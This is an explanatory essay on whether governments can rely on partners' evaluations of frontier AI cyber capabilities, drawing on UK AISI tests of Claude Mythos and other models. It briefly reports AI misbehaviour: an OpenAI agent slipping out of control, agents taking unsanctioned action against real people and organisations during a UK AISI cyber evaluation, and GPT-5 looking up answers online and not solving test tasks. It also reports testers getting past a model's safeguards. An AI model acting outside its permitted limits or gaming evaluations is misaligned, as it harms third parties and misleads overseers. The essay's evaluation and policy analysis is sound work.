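# Should Allies Rely on Foreign Assessments of Frontier AI Threats?

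## What does it mean to rely on another country's assessment of AI risk?

In May 2026 Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, told legislators that her office had to depend on British and American counterparts for knowledge of Claude Mythos, an AI model that no German authority had tested. She spoke in a closed committee meeting. Three of the legislators present described it to Politico, and the Croatian news site tportal relayed Politico's account.

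The companies that build the most capable AI systems are concentrated in the United States and China. A government elsewhere that wants to know how dangerous a new system is must either test it or rely on a partner for some part of the answer. The risk of relying on a partner depends heavily on which parts of the assessment the government accepts from that partner and which it handles itself.

### What an assessment contains

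A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Mythos was one when the American company Anthropic announced a preview of it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic claimed that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security holes in software, and it limited access to 12 named organisations and 30 unnamed ones, according to Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*.

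A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran two kinds on Mythos. One was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other was a simulated multi-step attack on a network. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement over earlier models on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attack.

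A *threat assessment* is a judgement of who could use a capability against whom, how soon and with what harm. It draws on evaluations, and on intelligence and police work about what hostile groups want, what they can afford and which of them already have the model. *Exposure* is how vulnerable a country's systems and institutions are to the capability.

People tend to call all of these "assessments", which hides differences in how well one country can use another's. Germany's statements in 2026 illustrate the distinction. Two were threat assessments. On 10 April, three days after Anthropic's announcement, the BSI judged that Mythos could considerably affect the cyber threat situation, and Plattner saw questions of national security in it, as t3n's *Claude Myhtos Preview* (2026) reported. In August the domestic intelligence service and the BSI jointly warned of growing dangers in cyberspace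 after an OpenAI agent had slipped out of control, according to n-tv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026). Plattner gave a judgement of exposure in December, when she said that German companies, public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure were insufficiently prepared for AI-driven attacks, and that smaller firms often lacked the people and the knowledge, according to Cyprus Mail's *German cyber chief warns firms, state ill-prepared for AI attacks* (2026). Germany made both kinds of judgement itself, but in the spring it lacked its own evaluation of the model, so it could not say from its own knowledge how good the model was.

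### From access to a protective measure

An evaluation doesn't protect anyone by itself. Someone has to get access to the model, test it, interpret the results, judge what they mean for a particular country, decide what to do, and then put a protective measure in place. A partner can take on the early steps much more easily than the later ones.

A country can rely on a partner's access to a model instead of its own as long as the partner has the same model the country is worried about, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos about a month after the model was announced. The newer version completed one simulated network, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts and another, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Both versions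 were called Mythos Preview. An ally still relying on the April findings in mid-May would have underestimated the model, even though the British had made no error.

A country also can't rely on a partner's access to a model if the partner has none. Plattner told the legislators that Chinese suppliers such as Alibaba had stopped publishing updates to models they used to release openly, and that they might not offer outsiders even the limited access Anthropic had given. If she is right, British and American testers may also have little to share about those models.

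Testing is the part of an assessment where foreign work can best replace national work. Whether a model can get through a given simulated network depends on the model and the test set-up, so the answer is the same in London and Bonn. An established tester may also have earlier results for comparison, which a newcomer lacks. UK AISI has run the same cyber-skill tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with its predecessors, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos moment*.

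Another country's interpretation of test results can only partly replace a state's own. In an April 2026 note, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the programmer Simon Willison relays Drew Breunig's observation that the model in the British tests did better the more tokens the testers spent (tokens are the units of text that a model processes and that users pay for). Willison (2026) also quotes Breunig's conclusion that defenders will have to outspend attackers in looking for security holes. A score obtained with a large budget is therefore little help in judging the danger without a view of who has such a budget and whom they would attack. Britain and Germany share many adversaries, so a British interpretation will often, but not always, suit Germany. A state can also judge a threat without any test. Plattner's warning about China, for example, rested on a change in what companies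 published, which is thin evidence because a company may stop releasing its models openly for purely commercial reasons.

A country mostly has to assess its own exposure to AI threats. A British evaluator cannot know how many German municipal utilities run outdated software or have nobody on staff to repair it. A partner's list of newly found flaws can still help, because many countries run the same commercial software. But each country has to find out for itself where the flawed software is running and what would stop working if it failed.

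Another country cannot make a state's decision unless that state has agreed to hand it over. In Germany, the response to an attack in progress depends on how critical the attack is, which the government judges above all from BSI warnings, according to the Bundestag press notice *Zuständigkeiten und Steuerung bei der Informationssicherheit* (2026). A British finding would therefore most naturally reach German decision-makers through the BSI, which would have to judge it credible enough to pass on. A foreign software company may write the fix that protects against the attack, but a domestic operator has to install it.

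### Degrees of dependence

Medicines regulators have used each other's findings for decades and have the most developed vocabulary for doing so. The standard guidance is the World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), which distinguishes two things that people conflate in ordinary speech.

WHO (2021) defines *reliance* as taking another authority's assessment into account and giving it significant weight in reaching one's own decision. The relying authority stays independent, responsible and accountable, even when it uses information from others. *Recognition* means accepting the other authority's decision without further assessment at home. WHO treats it as a special, more formal kind of reliance that usually needs binding legal provisions and should rest on evidence that the other authority's requirements are sufficient to meet one's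 own.

WHO's *Covid-19 vaccines*, a manual on safety surveillance, describes a scale that runs from independent decisions (no reliance) to mutual recognition (full reliance). The same scale can be applied to AI, from the most dependent position to the least.

1. Recognition. A German law might provide that whenever UK AISI places a model above a certain level of cyber capability, German operators must apply a fixed set of precautions, with no German review in between. The example is hypothetical, and such a law would need a settled scale of capability that both countries accept.
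2. Reliance. The BSI's position on Mythos in May 2026 is the plainest case. It took its knowledge of the model from partners and kept its own judgement of what to tell German operators.
3. Checking a partner's work. The receiving state goes through the partner's methods and records and repeats a sample of the tests. UK AISI publishes its testing platform, Inspect, as open-source software, so an allied institute with access to the same model could rerun part of a British evaluation and compare the results.
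4. Joint testing. Two states examine the same model, divide the work and share their findings, and each draws its own conclusion. UK AISI and its American counterpart did this in 2024 with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
5. Independent national evaluation. A government's own staff test the model with their own methods and their own access, as UK AISI did with Mythos.

These steps follow the WHO guidance fairly closely. WHO describes four levels of reliance for approving a medicine, each requiring more work from the relying authority. The authority can verify that the product is the same one the other authority assessed, confirm that the conclusions apply under national conditions, make a shortened assessment of the underlying data using the foreign report, or assess the product jointly. The first check, which WHO calls "sameness of product", is compulsory at every level, and the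 two versions of Mythos Preview show why an AI equivalent would have to be compulsory too. The second check corresponds to the judgement of exposure. A regulator in a hot country has to ask whether a drug that was stable in a temperate climate will remain stable in its own, however good the foreign laboratory was.

WHO also recommends that an authority work from the original assessment, but accepts that this will not always happen. A government that took its view of Mythos from the BSI in May would have been relying on an agency that itself relied on London and Washington.

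In its guidance, WHO says that reliance does not imply dependence. It calls for a capable local authority whose staff can use foreign information, and it wants reliance to build that capacity. By this standard, the German position in May was a weak form of reliance. The BSI kept the power to decide, but it had no access of its own to check what its partners told it, and Plattner presented the arrangement as a necessity. WHO does note that some regulators use reliance to gain expertise they lack at home, but the BSI already employs specialists who can read a technical report critically and lacked only access to the model.

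The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug regulator decides whether a product may enter its market, so a manufacturer that wants to sell there has a strong reason to hand over the documents it gave the first regulator. A government that refused to approve Mythos would not remove the danger, because someone abroad could still use the model against it. A developer that does not plan to sell the model widely also has less reason to cooperate.

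### Who produces the assessments

Six kinds of body supply the raw material, and they differ in what they can see.

- Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models first, with the fullest access and an obvious interest in the result.
- UK AISI, which the British government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models from several companies, in some cases with *pre-release access*, meaning before customers or the public can use them.
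- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security. Its current official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carries a newer name. NIST is the American standards institute to which it belongs.
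- The US National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, belongs to a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks that by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies under CAISI's leadership, according to NIST.
- National cyber agencies such as the BSI turn what they learn about threats into warnings and advice for domestic operators.
- The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

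UK AISI and CAISI mostly evaluate AI models' capabilities, while the cyber agencies mostly judge threats and exposure. An ally that wants an American assessment may therefore get quite different things depending on which agency it asks, and some of what the NSA knows will be classified.

### Why most allies have no developer at home to ask

Very few companies have the money, computing power and specialised staff to train a frontier model, and almost all of them are American or Chinese. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* notes that EU countries will depend on technology from those two states as long as Europe doesn't build its own frontier models. The developers also have close ties to their home governments. Europe does have AI companies, and members of the European Parliament who debated Mythos in the spring pointed to the French firm Mistral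 as the one to build on, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. But they were arguing for a European alternative because they did not think Europe had one yet.

A home government can get a developer's attention because it is a large customer, it can legislate, and its officials often know the company's engineers. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on testing before deployment (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). An ally has to ask for access as an outsider, and companies respond differently. OpenAI wrote to the European Commission in May 2026 to offer access to its most advanced model, according to Investor.bg's *Китай може би вече разработва свой Mythos*, while European authorities were still waiting for access to Mythos.

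Britain shows that a country can become a leading evaluator without owning the companies it evaluates. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American group, and UK AISI built its reputation in 2026 by testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access by agreement. Germany followed Britain's example in June 2026, when its National Security Council decided to set up an AI security institute. The industry association Bitkom wants the institute to stay as close as possible to the British model. In October the government told parliament that it was expanding its capacity for independent analysis of advanced models, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026). Like the British institute, the German one will start by asking a foreign company for access to its models.

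## How much of one country's model evaluation holds for another?

Until Germany's new institute gets access to models, German officials have to work from what partners tell them or publish, such as UK AISI's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. The scores in that report are for one version of one model, tested on networks the British testers had built and under conditions they chose.

### The simulated attack on a company network

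A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete all 32.

The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

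It failed on the second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents a site with industrial control equipment. UK AISI warned readers not to infer that the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. An ally with many old industrial plants could easily have taken false comfort from that failure. The newer version that UK AISI tested in May did get through Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

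UK AISI reported that the simulated networks in its April test had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that real networks often have. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once someone has given it access to the network. It could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A foreign government can adopt the institute's conclusion if it keeps all the qualifiers.

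### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are a small sample. A model behaves differently from one run to the next, so a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts would not necessarily succeed 30% of the time over a very large number of attempts.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is an exact 95% confidence interval. The lower end is about 7%, the underlying success rate at which three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation for the other results gives the following.

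| Model and simulated network | Successes | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. If both versions had the same underlying success rate, a gap at least as large as the one between three and six successes would occur by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The results on The Last Ones alone therefore don't prove that the newer version is better. Its completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that before. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview each succeeded three times in ten, but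 this doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 was as good, because one could have a true rate near 10% and the other near 60%.

An ally generally doesn't need to wait for better data before warning network operators, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. At a success rate of 7% per attempt, ten independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. At 30%, the chance is 97%. These figures overstate the attacker's chances, since a failed attempt on a real network may alert somebody. Even so, the risk at the bottom of the interval is high enough to justify telling operators of weakly defended systems to patch them.

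More attempts would narrow the interval. Thirty successes in 100 attempts, for example, would give a range of about 21% to 40%. But that range would still reflect only chance variation between runs on the same network. UK AISI had two such networks in May, and repeating the test on them could not show how success rates vary across the thousands of differently built networks in Britain, let alone in another country.

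### The test conditions behind a score

Testers make many choices before a test begins, some of which greatly affect the model's score. An ally can't interpret the score without knowing those choices.

The amount of computing a model may use during a test affects its score most on hard tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by UK AISI staff, compared up to 12 frontier models on seven sets of tasks. It raised token budgets well above the usual levels, let models summarise their earlier work to keep going, and allowed repeated answers. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, with wide variation. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points.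 On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A model may therefore score low only because it ran out of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish performance as a curve over a range of budgets instead of a single number. A curve would be more useful to an ally because its high end indicates what a hostile state could do with the model, and its low end indicates what a criminal with a few hundred euros could do. A government worried mainly about ransomware gangs needs a different part of the curve from one worried mainly about Russian military intelligence, and each can find its part only if the partner shares the whole curve.

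UK AISI sometimes sets a low token limit on purpose. To compare models over several years, it gives each one 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds results back to it. The institute acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. Its six longest tasks would each take a human expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the limit, and all six on every attempt without it.

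The effect of a larger token budget also depends on the model's version. In April, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expected it to get further with more. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer version and found that its progress on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a point that was high but short of full completion. The claim that a better-funded attacker would do better therefore had good support for the earlier version but much less for the newer one.

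Instructions and feedback also affect the result. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, performance rose on all five task sets where they measured this, including by 17 points on the exam-style questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether each answer was correct helped further on two of the five. In the cyber tests, the models learned whether they had completed the task but got no credit or hints for partial progress. This seems realistic, since an intruder can usually tell whether he controls a network.

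Outsiders overlook safeguards more often than any other test condition. A developer normally trains its public models to refuse requests for help with an attack, and may add filters. In late 2026, UK AISI tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Such a test measures what a model can do without those safeguards, which is useful to a government that fears theft of the model or misuse by someone with privileged access. A government that fears ordinary criminals using the public version also needs a separate test of how hard the safeguards are to get round.

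### How far different teams agree

Members of the international network of government AI institutes have run three joint exercises, which provide the best public evidence on whether two institutes testing the same model would report the same thing. The network designed the exercises to improve methods, not to judge particular models, so the participants looked for the causes of their disagreements.

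In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two public tests, one of school mathematics and one of reading comprehension. The reading test includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

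| Institute | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 points below the American one. The Singaporean, American and British teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to how the software extracted the answer from the model's text and how long the model could reason before the testers cut it off. After the correction, all three scores were within 1.6 points of each other. Singapore and the United States, which had used the same worked examples in their prompts, ended 0.2 points apart. Britain had used different examples, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

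The three teams' reading scores never converged, though no team had made a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning. The American and British F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains, differed by 9.4 points, even though the test was easy and widely used and anyone could download the model. Testing a model on a simulated network attack involves many more choices, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement there unless the teams settle those choices beforehand.

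In Singapore's case, a government that received only the 89.9 would have had no way of knowing it was wrong. The error came to light because two other teams had run the same test and all three opened their logs, and catching such errors is one benefit of having a second evaluator.

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with participants from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea.

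The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from testing conversation to testing *agents*, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands, the first of which Singapore led. It covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Models passed, by refusing or safely handling a task, less often than in the earlier exercises. The better of the two models passed at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and even the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier conversational exercise. The testers caution that the models, topics and amounts of data differed between exercises. Still, an ally should not apply a partner's reassuring report on a chatbot to an agent built on the same model.

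The same strand tested whether other AI models can mark the results. The two marking models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient than the humans. A partner that relies on automatic marking could therefore pass on results that are too favourable. Allies should ask what share of the results a person has checked.

In the second strand, UK AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models through two public sets of cyber tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the EU office took part. The three teams started with the same set-up, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then each changed different settings. This design measures the effect of settings better than it measures agreement between teams.

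In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) were somewhat surprised by how little most settings affected the results. The choice of task set had by far the largest effect. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool made a significant difference. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the success rate of one of the two models but did not affect the other's. One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the harder tasks it failed, yet doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes.

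McFadyen and colleagues found that this last result no longer held by the following spring, when newer models were still gaining from token budgets ten or twenty times as large. An ally that had written the 2.5 million token limit into a national standard in 2025 would have underestimated the models of 2026. UK AISI had warned that more capable models might behave differently, and it advised testers to check where extra tokens stop helping before each evaluation.

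In the same exercise, the two models ran into bugs in the virtual machines used for testing on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other means, but some failures may reflect the bugs more than the models' abilities. A country would need the transcripts to check for this, because the final percentages don't show it.

Before these agent tests, in late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested two models ahead of release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested Claude on biology, cyber attacks and software development, and also tested its built-in safeguards, which they could get past in most cases. The institutes mostly ran separate, complementary tests. This gave them wider coverage than either had alone, but their scores are weak evidence of whether the two teams would have reached the same result on the same test.

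### From a simulated network to a national one

Even if the partner ran sound tests on the right version of the model and disclosed all the settings, the receiving country still has to judge how far results from a simulated network apply to its own. The largest unknown is what effect the defenders would have.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker on simulated networks, first without defenders and then against AI agents that hardened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them. The attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with them. In one military-style scenario, it took over all 16 machines when they were undefended and none when they were defended.

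The quality of the defence mattered as much as its presence. On a simulated business network, a frontier model acting as defender cut the number of captured machines by 45%. A smaller model defending the same network spotted the attacker ten times faster, but then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defence. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes the smaller model, and others work for the supplier of some of the test networks. They therefore have an interest in showing that AI defence works, though they did report the smaller model's failure. On this evidence, no ally can reduce UK AISI's April score by a standard amount to account for defended networks. The right reduction could be anything from zero to the whole score, depending on how good the country's own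 security teams are.

A state can answer part of this question with its own tests. UK AISI tested several frontier models against a copy of its own cloud systems, with the same alarms as the real ones. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the models' activity as a security event. All the models found weaknesses worth fixing, and the institute thinks any recent language model would give defenders useful findings. A German agency could therefore test its own alarms this way with a model it can buy, without waiting for access to the newest one.

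Old and half-repaired systems also vary by country. The American research organisation RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made inside a target (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Networks that earlier intruders have left partly open may therefore be easier to attack than a newly built simulation.

Language matters in only some parts of an attack. When the American institute tested Llama 3.1 in 14 languages during the first joint exercise, the model did best in English and far worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. Software mostly behaves the same everywhere, so the 32 steps of The Last Ones should carry over to a network in Finland or Japan. But that test starts after the attacker already has access. Intruders often get in by deceiving an employee, and the British test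 did not measure how well a model can write a convincing email in Finnish.

UK AISI's most recent test narrows some of these gaps. Zero Energy, the simulation that the two Astra models faced, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even with so few runs, the exact 95% intervals put the underlying success rates of the two Astra models above roughly 74% and 72%, respectively.

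The test conditions again limit what an outsider can infer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team responded to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was switched off for technical reasons, and the network had no cloud login services, real users or legacy systems. A wrongly configured router also let the models start from a better position than UK AISI had intended. Some of these conditions made the attack easier, while the absence of legacy systems probably made it harder. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift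 in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

An ally can conclude from this that the Astra models, without safeguards, can find their own way through a well-configured Windows network that nobody is actively defending. Organisations everywhere run Windows, so the finding is useful to other countries, and repeating the test in each of them would add little. The result does not establish that attackers will breach an ally's ministries, or how soon they will try. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics discussing Mythos Preview pointed out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its launch brought no cyber catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, since attackers need time to adopt new tools and the public version has safeguards, but it is a reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of damage.

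Even a correct conclusion goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The institute also spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises British organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A foreign government that based its own risk analysis on British findings should first check how old those findings are.

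## When is a second, national evaluation worth its cost?

A government that doubts a British or American finding because of its age or the test conditions can pay for its own test. But a second good test may add little if both teams make the same mistakes.

### The case for relying on a partner

Few people know how to bring out everything a frontier model can do, and most of them work for the companies that build the models. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that it may be wasteful for public institutes to duplicate the companies' costly evaluations. The same reasoning applies to a second government repeating the first's work. Much of the cost is also fixed. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, puts the cost of a robust CAISI at $60 million a year. A country of five million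 people would need much the same engineers, computers and test networks to get any results.

Zelikow and colleagues want public institutes to be able to judge the quality of other people's tests rigorously and reach their own view, so governments would still need evaluators. Scarcity is therefore a good argument against repeating a partner's tests, but a weak one against hiring people who understand them.

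Separate national evaluations also burden developers, because a company that serves twenty governments has to arrange access twenty times. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis wants the US government to create a standards body for testing frontier models, based on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. He calls it a starting point for shared international standards. His company would benefit from a single set of tests, but the burden on developers is still real.

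But much national testing requires nothing from the developer. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testers ran that Chinese model on their own servers without using the company's service. Governments can buy access to the public versions of most closed models. National testing therefore burdens developers mainly when it involves unreleased models or versions with the safeguards switched off.

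Those versions also carry the greatest security risk. Each additional government with access is another place where someone could steal or misuse the model, or where a test could get out of hand. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. A newcomer would probably be slower to notice and stop such an incident than UK AISI, one of the most experienced public evaluators. Zelikow and colleagues compare the security this work needs with the rules for extreme biohazards. They favour building on the partnership between the British and American institutes, but advise against automatically extending it, even to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

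In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest giving more outsiders access through research interfaces and work on the company's own premises, without exposing trade secrets. This helps against theft, but it doesn't stop agents from acting outside a test. Supporters of independence have no complete answer to that problem. A new institute should have to prove that it can contain a test before anyone gives it a model without safeguards.

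Duplicating an evaluation can also delay a government's response. Thurnherr and colleagues hold that when harm may be close and no adequate test exists, whoever is quickest should develop one. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. An ally that insisted on finishing its own test before acting could easily have lost the four days between the assessment and the planned publication of the weights. But a government can avoid this delay by warning network operators based on its partner's result and correcting the warning later if necessary.

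### The case for testing at home

Thurnherr and colleagues see a need for several independent actors to replicate some evaluations. The 2024 joint exercise shows why, since Singapore's scoring error became apparent from the other teams' logs. In another example, published by NIST, CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had three times found an answer online instead of solving the task, and OpenAI's o3 had done so once. An institute that ran the same tasks with internet access and looked only at the scores would have overrated both models.

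The objection to a second evaluation is that the team running it is often less independent than it looks. CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with an agent from UK AISI's Inspect platform. An undiscovered bug in that agent could affect both British and American results. Germany's new institute would face the same risk if it closely copied the British institute, as Bitkom wants.

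Another reason to test at home is that foreign testers may overlook questions of national concern. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security, and a tester in Washington might never have thought to ask about them. A model's answers can also vary by language. NIST reports that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. We can't predict from those figures what the model would write in Estonian. Some questions also depend on secret information about a country's own networks, and Zelikow and colleagues expect some threat evaluations to need data only governments hold.

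Supporters of relying on foreign assessments can reply that Estonia could send its questions to a partner, which would cost far less than running its own institute. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, since many useful biology tests measure only whether a model can help with ordinary laboratory methods. A country's need to have its own questions answered therefore justifies employing a few people to write them, but not repeating the rest of the evaluation.

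Governments also need expertise to interpret a partner's test results. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that accurate interpretation can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm argues for national institutes in Europe on related grounds. He reports that the European Commission was still using GPT-4o in late 2025, and he thinks officials who work with outdated models don't realise what current ones can do. He also expects good institutes to build lasting relationships with developers and so obtain frontier models for their governments' own defence, which would be useful even if the partner's assessments were perfect.

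Reading a report takes fewer people than producing one, and Britain is willing to teach. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from UK AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Learning from UK AISI is probably the cheapest way for an ally to become skilled at reading reports, but people who learn only from UK AISI will tend to overlook the same things it does.

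### How shared errors reduce the value of a second test

Suppose an AI model has a dangerous capability, and the partner's evaluator and the national evaluator each miss it with probability p. The correlation between their errors is r. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 the national evaluator misses exactly what the partner misses.

Give each evaluator a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The score then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The probability that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together. This equals the product of the two averages, p², plus the covariance, which is r times the variance:

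P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If one test has a 20% chance of missing the danger (p = 0.2), adding a second cuts that chance to 4% if their errors are unrelated (r = 0) and to 12% at r = 0.5, but leaves it at 20% if their errors are identical (r = 1). Subtracting the formula from p gives the reduction in misses, (1 − r)·p(1 − p).

In the Kimi K3 assessment, r is close to 1. Two institutes signed it, but they ran one joint set of tests. The way they had to host the model limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. If the hosting had weakened the model, both governments would have underestimated it. The institutes disclosed these limits and called the results preliminary. An ally should count the assessment as one evaluation.

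A second evaluator can help even if it is less accurate than the first. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss is p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)). Suppose a partner misses 20% of dangerous capabilities. A new institute that misses 50% would bring the joint miss rate down to 10% if their errors were uncorrelated. A new institute as good as the partner, but with r = 0.9, would bring it down only to 18.4%. A new institute may therefore contribute more by using different methods than by matching its partner's skill.

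### When the second test pays

The reduction in misses only matters if the danger exists and the country can do something about it. A second test pays when

D × (1 − r)·p(1 − p) × L > C + T

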